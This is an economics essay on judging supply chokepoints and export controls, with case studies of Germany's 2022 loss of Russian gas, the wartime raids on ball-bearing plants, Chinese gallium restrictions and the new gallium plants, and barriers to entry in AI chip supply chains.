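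Older estimates are higher mainly because they come from comparing countries with high and low tariffs at one point in time. If buyers in one country have a lasting taste for another's products, their government may keep the tariff on those products low, and trade that would have happened anyway then looks like an effect of the low tariff. Using this method with the usual statistical controls, Boehm and colleagues obtained an elasticity of about 7. When they also controlled for lasting ties between each pair of countries, the estimate fell to about 1.

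In a simple trade model in which each country makes its own version of a good, the long-run estimate of about 2 equals σ. With σ at 2, the price-index formula reduces to 1/(1 − ω), so losing 90 percent of the foreign basket (ω = 0.9) multiplies its cost by 10 rather than 1.6.

Clayton and colleagues use 2 as the lowest value of σ in their sensitivity analysis. If σ for goods and non-financial services is 2, and h is again half of σ, the American coalition's power from these inputs rises from 11 to 62 log points in the example above, and finance's share of the coalition's power falls from about 40 percent to about 10 percent. The contrast with China remains, because China controls so little foreign finance. But the claim that finance is a major source of American power depends on goods being much easier to replace than financial services, and the evidence for that is weak.

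The one-year estimate of σ is below 1, where the price-index formula stops working. At a σ of 1 or less, the model treats every version as indispensable, so losing even a minor supplier makes the basket infinitely expensive. Real firms would find some way to cope, so a constant σ can't describe a complete cut-off in the first year. The estimates still show that switching takes most of a decade and that a control does much more harm in its first year than in its seventh.

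After one year, the elasticities of eleven broad product groups ranged from about 0.5 to 1.5. In the long run, they ranged from 0.75, for groups such as optical and precision instruments, to about 5, for groups such as leather goods and textiles. Nearly everything is hard to replace in the first year, so a shortage soon after a control starts is poor evidence of a lasting chokepoint.

Tariff estimates have another weakness as a guide to input controls. They measure how buyers respond to a modest price change when every supplier is still available, but a control removes some suppliers completely. The buyers who switch because of a small tariff are presumably those who can do so most easily. The estimates are also averages over many products, and *Hidden Exposure* (Baldwin, Freeman and Theodorakopoulos, 2023) cites research that finds less substitution at a detailed level than in the economy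 as a whole.

Some independent evidence suggests that governments take substitutability into account. In *International Power*, Liu and Yang (2025) measured the gap between two countries' dependence on each other's exports, giving extra weight to sectors with low trade elasticities. They compared this measure with 19 million recorded diplomatic events between 2001 and 2021, including offers to negotiate and military threats. When the gap widened by one standard deviation, such events became 38 percent more frequent the next year. The effect was stronger for dependence in sectors where buyers find it hard to switch. This suggests that hard-to-replace inputs give more leverage in negotiations, but it doesn't show how much harm a control would do.

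### Asking engineers

Nobody can estimate σ from trade statistics for a single chemical or machine whose buyers have hardly ever changed supplier, but an analyst can ask the people who use it. Before a chip factory accepts a chemical from a new supplier, its engineers check that the chemical meets the specification, run it through the production line and count how many of the resulting chips work. A chemical can fail this process, called supplier qualification, even if its description and formula match those of the old one. An analyst can therefore learn a lot by asking a factory which other suppliers it has already qualified and what it would have to change to use the rest.

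For *Assessment of Vulnerability to Disruptions to the Supply of Semiconductors*, researchers asked 21 semiconductor experts from six sectors which chips would be the most catastrophic to lose. They also traced where the components of a drone and a smartphone came from. Interviews like these can reveal constraints that are missing from trade records. But experts may never have tried the substitutes they dismiss, and 21 people can't cover every device in detail.

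### The University of Virginia's study of lock-in

In the July instalment of its *Microelectronics Supply Chain Analysis* (2025), the National Security Data and Policy Institute (NSDPI) at the University of Virginia looked for a method that would cover many microelectronics materials at once. Its researchers used network analysis and machine learning to find countries that have a large effect on trade flows and export an unusual mix of products. A country with both features may be hard to replace, presumably because no other country has similar mines and factories. The researchers then examined possible substitutes case by case for the countries at the top of the list.

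The method picked out the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Turkey, the United States and Japan. NSDPI acknowledges that the method gave too little weight to China. This is a serious failure for a measure of lock-in, because China dominates rare-earth refining.

NSDPI also identifies a problem with every measure based on trade. Trade records look the same whether factories buy from Japan because nobody else can make what they need or because they have always bought there and see no reason to change. A Japanese export control would do lasting damage only in the first case.

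Exposure again depends on which country is targeted. NSDPI's June report in the same series finds that the United States is especially exposed to exporters of processed inputs, such as China, Britain and Germany. China depends less on its suppliers overall but relies heavily on Brazil, Myanmar and Thailand.

### What trade categories hide

Customs officials record goods under standard codes, and even the most detailed international codes can be too broad to isolate an input. NSDPI's April report matched 18 materials to these codes. Gallium shares its codes with indium, niobium and other metals. Photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings that chipmakers use to print circuits, share theirs with other photographic chemicals. Japan had 73 percent of the photoresist market in 2022, and the trade data understate its dominance.

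Trade can also look less concentrated than production, because materials pass through several countries on their way to the user. China produces 99 percent of the world's low-purity gallium, but the United States and other countries refine gallium and export it, which lowers the measured concentration. The United States is also the leading exporter of rare gases in the trade records, yet factories in Mariupol, Ukraine, made most of the world's neon, which chipmakers use in lasers. Counting exporters would therefore have overstated the alternatives to Ukrainian neon.

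Finer categories would reveal more chokepoints, since a country with a modest share of "machinery" may supply nearly all of one kind of machine. But Clayton and colleagues point out that precise elasticities are hard to find for finer categories, and that most countries don't publish domestic production figures for them.

### Substitutes that depend on the same source

Suppose a company buys magnets in equal amounts from Japan, Germany and Vietnam, and all three suppliers buy their rare-earth metal from China. A Chinese control on the metal can stop all three, even though no country supplies more than a third of the company's magnets. The value of ω for China is zero in the magnet trade and 100 percent in the metal trade.

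Companies can seldom trace such links themselves. General Motors had 856 direct suppliers and about 18,000 more in the tiers below, according to research cited by Baldwin and colleagues, who instead used input-output tables. These tables record what each industry in each country buys from every other industry.

If an American carmaker buys $100 of parts from Canada, its "face value" exposure is $100 to Canada and nothing to China. If the Canadian firm spends $20 of that on Chinese components, the "look-through" measure also counts $20 of exposure to China, then whatever went into those components, and so on. When A is the table of direct purchases per dollar of output, the exposures at each step add up to

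A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The right-hand side covers the whole endless chain in one calculation.

By this measure, China had become the most important foreign supplier to more than 90 percent of American manufacturing sectors by 2018, according to Brookings' summary of *Hidden Exposure*. Baldwin and colleagues still consider the overall exposure modest, because American manufacturers get over 80 percent of their industrial inputs at home. They recommend that policymakers worry about individual products rather than manufacturing as a whole.

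A high look-through exposure doesn't imply a chokepoint either. Baldwin and colleagues stress that input-output tables contain no elasticities, so they don't measure how easily buyers can switch suppliers. The American textile industry relies heavily on materials that originate in China, but switching is fairly easy because many countries export textiles. Truck transmissions are more complex and harder to replace. The tables also cover only whole industries, so they can show that American electronics firms depend on Chinese metals but not that they depend on one particular metal.

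σ can be misleading when suppliers depend on the same source. If a tariff on Vietnamese magnets leads buyers to switch to Thai ones, a statistician will find a high elasticity of substitution between the two countries. That elasticity is a good guide to what would happen if Vietnam stopped exporting, but it is useless for predicting the effect of a Chinese export control if both countries' magnets contain Chinese metal. Clayton and colleagues' power estimates leave out such indirect links, including the Chinese content of Vietnam's exports to the United States, so they probably understate China's power.

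To judge how easily a buyer of rare earths can switch suppliers, an analyst may have to look at processing as well as mining. China accounts for nearly 60 percent of mine production and other countries mine the rest, but NSDPI notes that mines in the United States and Myanmar often send their ore concentrates to China for processing. A buyer who signed a contract with one of those mines would still depend on China for usable metal.

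## How far buyers can do without the input

A buyer who can't find another supplier can still use less of the input, replace it with something else, or import products made with it. When gas became scarce in Germany in 2022, households turned down their thermostats and some glassmakers switched their furnaces to fuel oil. The chemical company BASF cut its German production of ammonia, which takes a great deal of gas to make, and brought in ammonia from its plants abroad.

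Buyers can also redesign a product to need less of the input. For example, an AI developer short of chips might look for ways to train models with less computation. Buyers can recycle metals, but not fuels, up to the amount of scrap available. They can also outbid other buyers, which keeps their own factories running but shifts the shortage to someone else.

### Why average use overstates need

Dividing the value of everything made with an input by the tonnes used usually overstates the harm from losing a few tonnes, because buyers give up the least valuable uses first. For example, Krishnan estimates in *How to Score Economic Security* that roughly 40 percent of American gallium consumption goes into power devices for civilian goods such as consumer electronics and car chargers. Within months, the makers of these devices could switch to silicon carbide or accept lower performance.

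Suppose an industry uses 100 tonnes of a metal. Users of 40 tonnes could do without it or use a substitute at a loss of $5,000 a tonne. The other 60 tonnes go into products that nobody can make without the metal, and each missing tonne costs $200,000. The average loss across all 100 tonnes is $122,000 a tonne.

| Tonnes lost | Loss estimated from the average | Loss if users cut the least valuable uses first |
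|---|---|---|
| 30 | $3.7 million | $0.15 million |
| 60 | $7.3 million | $4.2 million |
| 90 | $11 million | $10.2 million |

The average overstates the harm from losing 30 tonnes by a factor of 24, but it is nearly right for a loss of 90 tonnes. Giving up low-value uses therefore protects a buyer well against a partial cutoff but hardly at all against an almost complete one.

The right-hand column also assumes that the remaining metal reaches the users who need it most. If officials cut every user's allocation by 30 percent, the loss would be $3.7 million, the same as the estimate based on the average. High prices can move the metal to its most valuable uses, and so can rationing if officials know which uses those are.

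### When a small input can stop production

The opposing view is based on products that need a set amount of an input for each unit of output and have no substitute for it. Such an input may account for only 2 percent of a factory's costs, but losing it stops all production. Krishnan uses this example to argue that the short-run damage depends on the value of everything made with the input, and cites the economists David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi in support.

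Hulten's theorem states that if an industry becomes one percent less productive, national output falls by one percent times the industry's sales as a share of GDP. Electricity producers and the retailer Walmart each have sales of about 4 percent of American GDP, so the theorem implies that the same productivity loss in either would reduce output equally. Baqaee and Farhi (2019) show in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* that this holds only for small shocks. A large loss of electricity would do far more damage than a similar loss at Walmart, because other industries can't easily replace electricity.

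As a shortage develops, the share of spending that goes to an input shows how far buyers can do without it. If they can't do without it, its price rises faster than the quantity falls, and its share of spending grows. World spending on oil rose from 2 percent of GDP in 1972 to almost 8 percent in 1980. According to *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy* (Baqaee 2025), a further loss of oil in 1980 would therefore have done four times as much damage as a loss of the same size in 1972. Allowing for this effect nearly triples Baqaee and Farhi's estimate of the harm from the 1970s oil shocks, from 0.23 to 0.61 percent of world output, which is still far from production stopping.

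A standard production model covers both views. Let a be the input's share of costs, g the fraction of the input that remains, and Ed the elasticity of demand for it. If the supply of labour, machines and everything else stays the same, the fraction of output that remains is

(a × g^(−k) + 1 − a)^(−1/k), where k = (1 − Ed)/Ed

As Ed approaches zero, the proportions in which inputs are combined become fixed, and output falls by the same percentage as the input. The table shows the loss of output when the input makes up 1 percent of costs, which is roughly the share for gas in Germany.

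| Input lost | Ed = 0 | Ed = 0.05 | Ed = 0.1 | Ed = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 2.7% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 30% | 11% | 2.3% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 36% | 18% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 87% | 83% | 2.3% |

*The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) emphasises the top row, where a tiny amount of flexibility, an elasticity of 0.05 instead of zero, reduces the loss from 20 percent to 2.7 percent. But the bottom row matters more for a chokepoint with a controlled share of 90 percent. In that row, even an elasticity of 0.1 helps very little, so the fixed-recipe view is nearly right.

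How easily buyers can replace an input also depends on how long they have. A glassmaker can't convert a furnace from gas to oil overnight, but may be able to in a few months. The answer also differs between a single factory and a whole economy. When gas is expensive, factories that need a lot of it lose business to those that need little, so total gas use falls even if no factory changes how it makes its products.

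A shortage can spread along a supply chain when buyers can't import the intermediate products they need. For example, a lack of gas stops the production of glass, then of bottles, and then of medicines. If the bottle maker can buy foreign glass, the shortage spreads no further. Imports don't help if the control also covers glass, or if foreign glassmakers have lost their gas too.

### Germany without Russian gas

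Germany's experience in 2022 tested these ideas. The country had been getting about 55 percent of its gas from Russia, mostly by pipeline, and had no terminal of its own for importing liquefied gas by ship.

On 7 March, less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, *What if?* (Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues, 2022) forecast that a complete stop to Russian energy would cost Germany 0.5 to 3 percent of GDP in the short run. The paper assumed that other suppliers could replace only a little of the gas, leaving a gap of 50 percent of consumption. Power stations could cut that gap by 20 percentage points by burning coal instead, leaving other users with a shortfall of 30 percent. A detailed model of 40 countries and 30 industries put the cost at 0.2 to 0.3 percent of GDP. A simpler and more pessimistic model, with an elasticity of 0.1, gave 2.2 percent.

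Others expected much worse. Germany's central bank estimated a loss of up to 5.1 percent. Studies funded by trade unions and a business association estimated losses of 6 to 12.7 percent, and the head of an industry-financed institute warned of up to three million more unemployed. BASF's chief executive asked whether Germany wanted to destroy its entire economy.

Russia reduced its gas deliveries to Germany in June 2022 and stopped those through the main pipeline at the end of August. Between July 2022 and March 2023, Germany lost Russian gas equal to 41 percent of its usual consumption. Extra imports from other countries, above all Norway, replaced 33 percentage points of this. Germany also put more gas into storage than usual, so consumption still had to fall by 20 percent. The table compares the reductions with those that Bachmann and several co-authors had projected shortly before the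 final cutoff.

| Users | Usual consumption (TWh) | Consumption, July 2022 to March 2023 (TWh) | Fall | Projected fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 373 | 276 | 26% | 26% |
| Households and small businesses | 339 | 281 | 17% | 16% |
| Power stations | 87 | 85 | 2% | 45% |
| Total | 799 | 642 | 20% | 25% |

Power stations saved almost nothing because faults at French nuclear reactors and a drought had made other electricity scarce.

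German GDP grew by 1.9 percent in 2022, despite falling by 0.4 percent in the last quarter, and then stagnated through the first three quarters of 2023. These figures don't measure the loss directly, because nobody knows how fast Germany would have grown with Russian gas. But a loss of 12 percent would mean the economy had been on course to grow by about 12 percent, which is absurd. The evidence therefore rules out the largest forecast losses more firmly than it confirms the 0.5 to 3 percent range.

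The damage was concentrated in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals, paper and metals, where output fell by almost 20 percent. These industries make up only about a sixth of German industrial production, and output elsewhere declined slightly. Moll and colleagues found no sign of a cascade, and imports of several energy-intensive products rose. They cite research showing that 300 products, most of them widely traded, account for about 90 percent of industrial gas use.

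### Objections to the German evidence

Moll and Schularick were among the original forecasters, so they were assessing their own predictions, but they did check whether mild weather explained Germany's gas savings. The winter averaged 2.9°C, slightly colder than the previous four. Over the whole of 2022, the need for heating was a little below its long-term trend, which explains about 13 percent of the gas saved that year. The year looks milder when compared with the average of the previous decade, but even then most of the saving had other causes.

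Subsidies are a more serious complication. The government paid part of customers' gas bills, which moved some of the loss to taxpayers and helped support other spending. But it based the payment on past consumption, so customers still had a reason to use less gas. Suppose a household used to burn 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year and the price rose from 5 to 25 cents per kilowatt-hour. The government paid the difference between 25 and 12 cents on 80 percent of past use, or €1,040. If the household used the same amount as before, it paid €1,460 instead of €2,500, but each kilowatt-hour it saved still cut the bill by 25 cents.

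The economist James Hamilton, in a comment published with Moll and colleagues' article, gave more weight to trade. Germany used to pass much of its Russian gas on to its neighbours. Its pipeline imports fell by about 6 billion cubic metres a month, but its exports also fell, and its net imports fell by only about 2 billion. Other European countries absorbed part of the loss by using less gas. A country that had to absorb the whole loss would have fared worse.

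Hamilton also objected that the production model holds employment and the use of machinery constant, which excludes a recession by assumption. Moll and colleagues agree that the forecast's biggest omission was probably the effect of lower consumer spending.

It is harder to tell whether the cutoff caused lasting industrial decline. German output had barely grown since 2019, so the stagnation began before the gas crisis. But closing a chemical plant permanently does more economic damage than pausing it for a winter, and a study with data up to autumn 2023 could not tell permanent closures from temporary ones. Importing ammonia protects the factories that use it but leaves the domestic ammonia industry smaller.

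Germany's experience is good evidence against judging a chokepoint's strength by the share of supply it controls, since Russia supplied more than half of Germany's gas but consumption had to fall by only a fifth. It is weaker evidence about what happens when buyers lose nearly all of an input. At the conference where the article was presented, Rebecca Freeman suggested that gas buyers may have found it unusually easy to change suppliers. Another participant pointed out that the recent semiconductor shortage had done more economic damage.

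### The raids on German ball bearings

During the Second World War, economists in the Enemy Objectives Unit at the American embassy in London looked for indispensable inputs by judging possible bombing targets on their "cushion" and "depth". The cushion was everything Germany could draw on before its armed forces suffered, including stocks, idle factories, substitutes and supplies diverted from civilian use. Depth was how far a product was from being used in battle. The loss of a machine-tool factory might not affect the fighting for many months, while the loss of a fuel depot could affect it within days.

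Ball bearings looked like an excellent target because nearly every vehicle and aircraft engine needed them, and plants around Schweinfurt made about half of Germany's supply. American bombers attacked Schweinfurt on 17 August and 14 October 1943. By September, after the first raid, output there had fallen to 35 percent of its earlier level. That drop alone would have cut Germany's total bearing production by about a third.

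After the war, the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, an official inquiry, found no evidence that the raids on German ball-bearing plants had measurably reduced essential arms production. German industry was much better able to cope with the attacks than the planners had thought. Manufacturers drew on their stocks and redesigned equipment to use simpler bearings. The bombs also damaged buildings more than machines, and the bearing industry moved much of its production elsewhere.

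The raids were an incomplete test, however, because the Americans lost about 60 bombers in the October attack and did not return to Schweinfurt in force for four months. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, later wrote that sustained attacks on all the bearing plants would have stopped arms production within four months. His judgment is speculative, but it fits the production model, in which a little flexibility can make up for a shortfall of a third but is useless when the shortfall is 90 percent. Attacks on fuel plants in 1944 came closer to a complete cutoff. German aviation fuel production fell from about 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September, and much of the air force could no longer fly.

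In *The Economics of Target Selection for the Combined Bomber Offensive* (1962), the economist Mancur Olson drew a broader lesson from the bearing raids. He argued that few goods are indispensable, because people can usually fulfil the same purpose in another way. His *The Economics of the Wartime Shortage* (1963) applied the argument to Britain's food supply in three wars. Britons didn't have to eat any particular food. Farmers ploughed up pasture to grow grain, which feeds more people per acre than livestock does, and millers turned more of each grain into flour. On this view, the harm from losing a good is the extra cost of the next-best way to serve its purpose.

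Olson's argument helps correct lists of "essential" inputs, but it works best when a country has time and spare resources. The next-best way to meet the same need may also be so expensive or slow that the good is indispensable in practice, as aviation fuel was in 1944.

### Estimating the elasticity before a cutoff

Economists usually estimate the elasticity of demand from how consumption responded to past price changes. Bachmann and colleagues cite a review of nearly 2,000 such estimates for different kinds of energy, which puts the elasticity for natural gas at 0.18 within a year and 0.68 in the longer run. A study of British manufacturers found a short-run elasticity of 0.16 for all uses together, but more than three times as much for heating processes. How much households respond to price also varies with the season. One American study found that they hardly respond in summer, when they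 have little heating to cut.

The German episode offers a rough check on these figures. Spending on gas rose from about 1 percent of national expenditure to about 4 percent at its peak, while gas use fell by 20 percent. In the production model, these changes imply an elasticity of about 0.14 and an output loss of about 0.5 percent. These estimates are approximate because the peak was brief and many customers' contracts delayed the price rise.

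Bachmann and colleagues warn that elasticities are hard to estimate for large changes. In the metal example, a modest price rise would persuade the users of the first 40 tonnes to stop, and a statistician would conclude that demand was elastic. That estimate would understate the harm from a large cutoff because it would not reflect demand for the other 60 tonnes. An estimate can also overstate the harm, because a factory may pay to redesign its product only if the price triples and the owner expects it to stay high.

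An analyst can supplement past prices with a list of uses that records how much of the input each use takes, what users could switch to, and how long switching would take. Krishnan proposes publishing the share of consumption that a country could give up within 180 days without unacceptable harm. Krishnan calls this share "demand elasticity", but it doesn't measure a response to price, so an analyst can't use it in the formulas above.

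Such a list depends on information from companies, which may exaggerate their needs to discourage a policy or to secure supplies. Their statements to investors can be more revealing. The economist Tarek Hassan, also commenting on Moll and colleagues, analysed German firms' earnings calls. In March 2022, BASF's chief executive warned the public of the worst crisis since the Second World War. On a call in April, the company's managers told investors that they could cut gas use by up to half without stopping production.

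The production model also shows how much buyers would end up spending at an assumed elasticity, which provides another check on that assumption. With an elasticity of 0.05, a 30 percent shortfall would push gas spending to about 90 percent of German output. No economy would spend that much on gas, so the 11 percent loss in the table is not a credible forecast. Even the more cautious assumption of 0.1 implies a share of 20 percent, five times the peak Germany reached with its smaller shortfall.

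## What it costs a new supplier to enter

When buyers cannot switch suppliers or manage with less, they need someone new to start making the input. Whether anyone does depends on barriers to entry, the obstacles newcomers face.

Economists disagree about which costs count as barriers to entry. Joe Bain, in *Barriers to New Competition* (1956), included any advantage that lets established firms keep prices above the competitive level for years without attracting newcomers. George Stigler, in *The Organization of Industry* (1968), included only costs that newcomers bear and established firms do not. Suppose a new factory costs $5 billion, and the first firm in the industry paid the same for its own. Bain would call the expense a barrier if it kept newcomers out, but Stigler would not, because both firms face the same cost.

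Bain's definition is more useful for judging input controls. A government that withholds an input wants to know whether outside suppliers will appear, and a $5 billion factory may deter them even if the incumbent once paid the same. The definition also suggests measuring the barrier by how far the price can rise above established producers' costs before a new supplier enters.

### The main barriers and how to measure them

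Some of an entrant's spending is sunk, meaning the entrant can't recover it by selling the plant. A warehouse has other uses, but equipment for extracting one metal is worth little if that metal's price collapses. The usual indicator is capital per unit of yearly capacity.

A plant may also have to be large to produce at low cost. The minimum efficient scale is the smallest output at which the cost per unit is close to its lowest. If it equals a third of the demand open to newcomers, the market has room for at most three efficient plants, and each investor must take the other two into account. An analyst can therefore express the output of one efficient plant as a share of that demand.

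Much know-how exists only in the habits of experienced staff, so an entrant with the same machines may waste more material and make more defective products. An analyst can estimate the added cost by comparing the entrant's unit cost with the incumbent's, after adjusting for differences in wages, energy prices and plant size.

Patents are a weaker barrier against a state than against a rival firm. A patent discloses how an invention works, and a government facing a control on an input may refuse to enforce patents held by owners in the country that imposed it. Courts in other countries can still block the new supplier's exports, so the relevant patents are those in force where it hopes to sell.

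An entrant may depend on machines or materials that only one or two firms make. The Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* (2024) gives the example of the Dutch company ASML, whose chip-printing machines depend on hundreds of highly specialised suppliers. The analyst can count the essential components that only one or two firms make, and note which of those firms the controlling government can command.

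A finished plant may still earn nothing at first, because chip factories have to qualify a new supplier's materials and regulators may require changes before the plant can run. Two rough indicators of this delay are the share of planned output ordered by customers that have qualified the materials and the number of permits still outstanding.

Finally, investors may fear that the incumbent will cut its prices once they have built a plant. According to *Chained to China*, a report by the USCC, which advises the US Congress, Chinese subsidies have repeatedly led to excess supply and depressed prices, driving competitors out of business. The incumbent's idle capacity, compared with the entrant's planned output, indicates how easily this could happen.

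The number of independent producers and the number of recent entries also reflect all these barriers together, but both can mislead if the analyst ignores profits. If established firms have earned high margins for years and nobody has joined them, the barriers must be high. A lack of entry is weaker evidence of barriers when margins were thin, because newcomers had little reason to try.

### Gallium before the controls

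The technical barriers to making primary, or low-purity, gallium are modest, and several other countries used to make it. China's chokepoint may therefore be weaker than its 99 percent share of the world's primary gallium suggests.

Gallium is mainly a by-product of aluminium production. *Gallium*, a US Geological Survey summary (Schnebele, 2026), gives the average gallium content of bauxite, the ore of aluminium, as about 50 grams per tonne. Refineries treat bauxite with caustic soda to obtain alumina, the raw material for aluminium, and some of the gallium dissolves in the liquid.

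DWER's *Works Approval* (2026), the environmental permit for a gallium plant at Alcoa's Wagerup refinery in Western Australia, describes the recovery process. The refinery will pipe its spent liquor through towers of resin that capture the gallium, and the liquor will then return to the refinery. The plant will wash the gallium off the resin, remove vanadium and other impurities, and use an electric current to deposit the metal in electrolytic cells. The permit allows the five production lines to treat up to 530 cubic metres of liquor an hour. At its planned output of 100 tonnes of gallium a year, the plant would recover about 11 kilograms from that volume.

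A new gallium producer needs an alumina refinery, or an agreement with the owner of one. Ore is plentiful, since the world's bauxite resources contain over a million tonnes of gallium, more than 1,000 times current yearly production.

Kazakhstan stopped making primary gallium in 2013, Hungary in 2015 and Germany in 2016. Ukraine probably stopped in 2022 because of the war. The first three clearly knew how to make it, so they most likely left because of low prices. China's alumina industry had grown rapidly, and AlCircle's *US gallium strategy* reports that analysts think Chinese oversupply discouraged competitors. Australia's resources minister, King, similarly explained her country's absence from the market in *Press conference launching gallium project*, saying gallium "was freely available on the open international market".

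Some of the closed plants may still exist. Schnebele estimates that producers outside China have the capacity to make about 120 tonnes a year, over six times American consumption, although they made only about 9 tonnes in 2025. Landes and Posner's correction would count all 120 tonnes as potential supply, which is probably too much. The countries with closed plants produced nothing in 2024 or 2025, even after China had restricted exports. Plants that have stood idle for a decade may be expensive to restart, or their owners may doubt that high prices will last.

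### What happened to exports and prices

China began requiring export licences for gallium in August 2023. That December it also banned exports of the technology for extracting the metal, which made entry harder for others. The ban on gallium sales to the United States followed in December 2024. Schnebele's figures show how American users fared:

| Year | Metal imports (tonnes) | Average import price ($ per kg) | Reported consumption (tonnes) | Gallium arsenide wafer imports (tonnes) |
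|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 8.9 | 277 | 17.1 | 306 |
| 2022 | 11.4 | 432 | 19.7 | 424 |
| 2023 | 11.4 | 365 | 17.8 | 163 |
| 2024 | 11.0 | 439 | 18.7 | 152 |
| 2025 (estimate) | 25.0 | 580 | 19.0 | 110 |

The average import price of gallium rose 59 percent between 2023 and 2025, but in 2025 it was only about a third higher than in 2022, before any controls. It rose much less than retail prices for high-purity gallium, partly because it covers all grades and a whole year. Consumption held steady, and metal imports more than doubled in 2025, when the ban was in force for most of the year. At 2025 consumption, the price increase since 2023 cost American users about $4 million a year, which is trivial for the electronics industry.

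Statistics on gallium metal would not show any harm to companies that buy their gallium in wafers, the thin discs of gallium arsenide on which manufacturers build chips and lasers. American imports of these wafers fell by almost three-quarters between 2022 and 2025. The controls can't have caused all of the fall, because most of it came in 2023 and the licence requirement applied only from August of that year.

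China's share of American gallium supply was also smaller than its share of world production. China provided about 53 percent of American gallium metal imports between 2018 and 2021, according to AsiaOne's *China approves first US gallium shipment since 2023, sources say* (2026). Since the ban, American buyers have relied more on Canada and Japan, which mostly recover gallium from scrap, much of it waste from making wafers. Recycling this waste makes the supply of primary metal last longer but can't replace the gallium that leaves the factory in finished products.

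China suspended the ban in November 2025, but exporters still needed licences, and Chinese customs data showed no gallium shipments to the United States. Officials did not approve one until around November 2026, and it was for less than a tonne. Exports to other countries were erratic, ranging from over 15 tonnes in October 2025 to 3 kilograms in April 2026. Nurmamat (2026) reports in *China resumes gallium exports to Japan after 4-month suspension* that sales to Japan stopped for four months before resuming.

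### The new gallium plants

The controls prompted many projects. The largest under construction is at Wagerup, where work began in August 2026. Its planned output of 100 tonnes a year would meet about 10 percent of world demand, according to Export Finance Australia's *Albanese Government supports Wagerup critical mineral project* (2026). The American government is investing about $174 million, according to Semiconductor Today's *US Department of War investing $174m in Alcoa’s alumina refinery*. Australia has committed nearly A$70 million, and Japan's government and the Japanese trading company Sojitz are also partners.

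The metals company METLEN is building a gallium plant in Greece with a capacity of 50 tonnes a year and plans to start production in the third quarter of 2027. According to Semiconductor Today's *Greece's METLEN signs second long-term commercial gallium supply agreement*, it expects to sell all its output in advance, and one Japanese chemical company has agreed to buy up to 16 percent of it. The United States has granted $29.9 million for a demonstration plant in Louisiana that would recover gallium and scandium from industrial waste. Companies have announced further projects in Canada, Kazakhstan and South Korea. In late 2026 Wagerup and the Greek plant were still under construction, and nearly all primary gallium still came from China.

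The American contribution to Wagerup alone equals $1,740 per kilogram of yearly capacity. If investors expected ten years of good prices and wanted their money back without interest, $174 of each kilogram's price would have to go towards construction. If they expected only three good years, the figure would be $580, the entire average import price in 2025. The true figures are higher because other partners are also paying.

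The main barrier to entering the gallium market is the risk of losing the investment rather than the difficulty of making the metal. Investors have reason to expect only a few profitable years. In 2025 China had about 700 tonnes of unused yearly capacity, seven times Wagerup's planned output. AlCircle puts American production costs more than 20 percent above China's and quotes the economist Ian Lange's warning about new supply: "The market is so small it would crash." China could also remove much of the demand for non-Chinese gallium by allowing exports again.

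Governments have taken on part of that risk. Under preliminary terms that Alcoa announced in October 2025, the American and Australian governments would invest in the plant and receive gallium in proportion to their stakes, so it would have buyers even if China flooded the market.

The American investment is over 40 times the yearly cost of the price increase since 2023. It makes sense mainly as insurance against a more complete cutoff. Schnebele finds no effective substitutes for gallium-based chips in many military uses, and China still refuses to supply American military users.

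### Counting producers of nuclear goods and AI chips

The number of producers is easy to compare across industries. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of governments, coordinates controls on dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. Each of these goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, according to a 2019 count by Doyle (cited in Belfield, 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). Many steps in making advanced AI chips have only one to three manufacturers.

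When a good has fewer producers, a coalition has fewer firms to control and the target has fewer alternative suppliers. But the number of governments matters as much as the number of firms. Belfield notes that the leading chip suppliers are concentrated in the United States and four allies: Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. If the same five governments had jurisdiction over all 59 makers of some nuclear good, they could in principle restrict its supply too, although enforcement would be harder.

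The gallium and AI chip industries are both highly concentrated, so profits help to distinguish them where a count of producers can't. Belfield observes that near-monopolies in the chip supply chain have kept high margins despite other companies' attempts to compete, and infers that barriers to entry are high. Gallium, by contrast, had few producers because making it outside China earned little profit.

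### How a control changes the incentive to enter

Before a control, a new supplier must match the incumbent's price and quality. Afterwards, the target's buyers may accept a worse or more expensive product because they can't get the original. The control in effect guarantees the newcomer a market, and the target's government has a reason to add subsidies. Past entry is therefore a poor guide to entry after a cutoff, and estimates of outside supply based on it may be too low.

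Ansgar Baums, writing for the Stimson Center, argues that American export controls helped Chinese chip suppliers win domestic customers. A state fund set up in 2014 had raised roughly $20 billion for the industry, with unimpressive results. Foreign products were better and cheaper, so Chinese technology companies didn't want to buy from local suppliers. After the controls took away that choice, Huawei began sending engineers to improve its Chinese suppliers, and it replaced Qualcomm's chips in its Mate 60 Pro phone. Baums calls deliberately removing controlled technology from a product "designing out", and predicts that the practice will continue even if the controls end.

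Much of Baums's evidence comes from interviews and company statements, and chip companies that lose sales to export controls have a reason to call them futile. Better management of the subsidies may also have helped. Chinese authorities were already investigating chip executives for corruption in the summer of 2022, before the broad American controls that October.

*Securing Technological Leadership* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, identified 732 Chinese companies, universities and other institutions on American restriction lists. It used records of who supplies whom to compare American firms that had supplied these targets with similar firms in the same industry that had not.

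The targeted Chinese firms made up for lost American suppliers by forming relationships with new Chinese ones. They also seem to have bought more from existing suppliers in other countries, whose revenues rose. Those extra purchases went to established suppliers that the controls did not cover, not to new entrants. The study counts relationships and revenue, so a Chinese firm that replaced an excellent American component with a mediocre local one would appear to have found a substitute.

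American suppliers ended relationships even with Chinese firms that were not on the lists, probably because they feared those firms would resell to the targets. Over the next three years, they formed no additional relationships at home or in friendly countries to replace the lost customers. Their share prices fell by 2.5 percent relative to what market movements would have predicted, which erased $130 billion in market value. Their revenues, profits and employment also fell, but their capital investment did not fall significantly.

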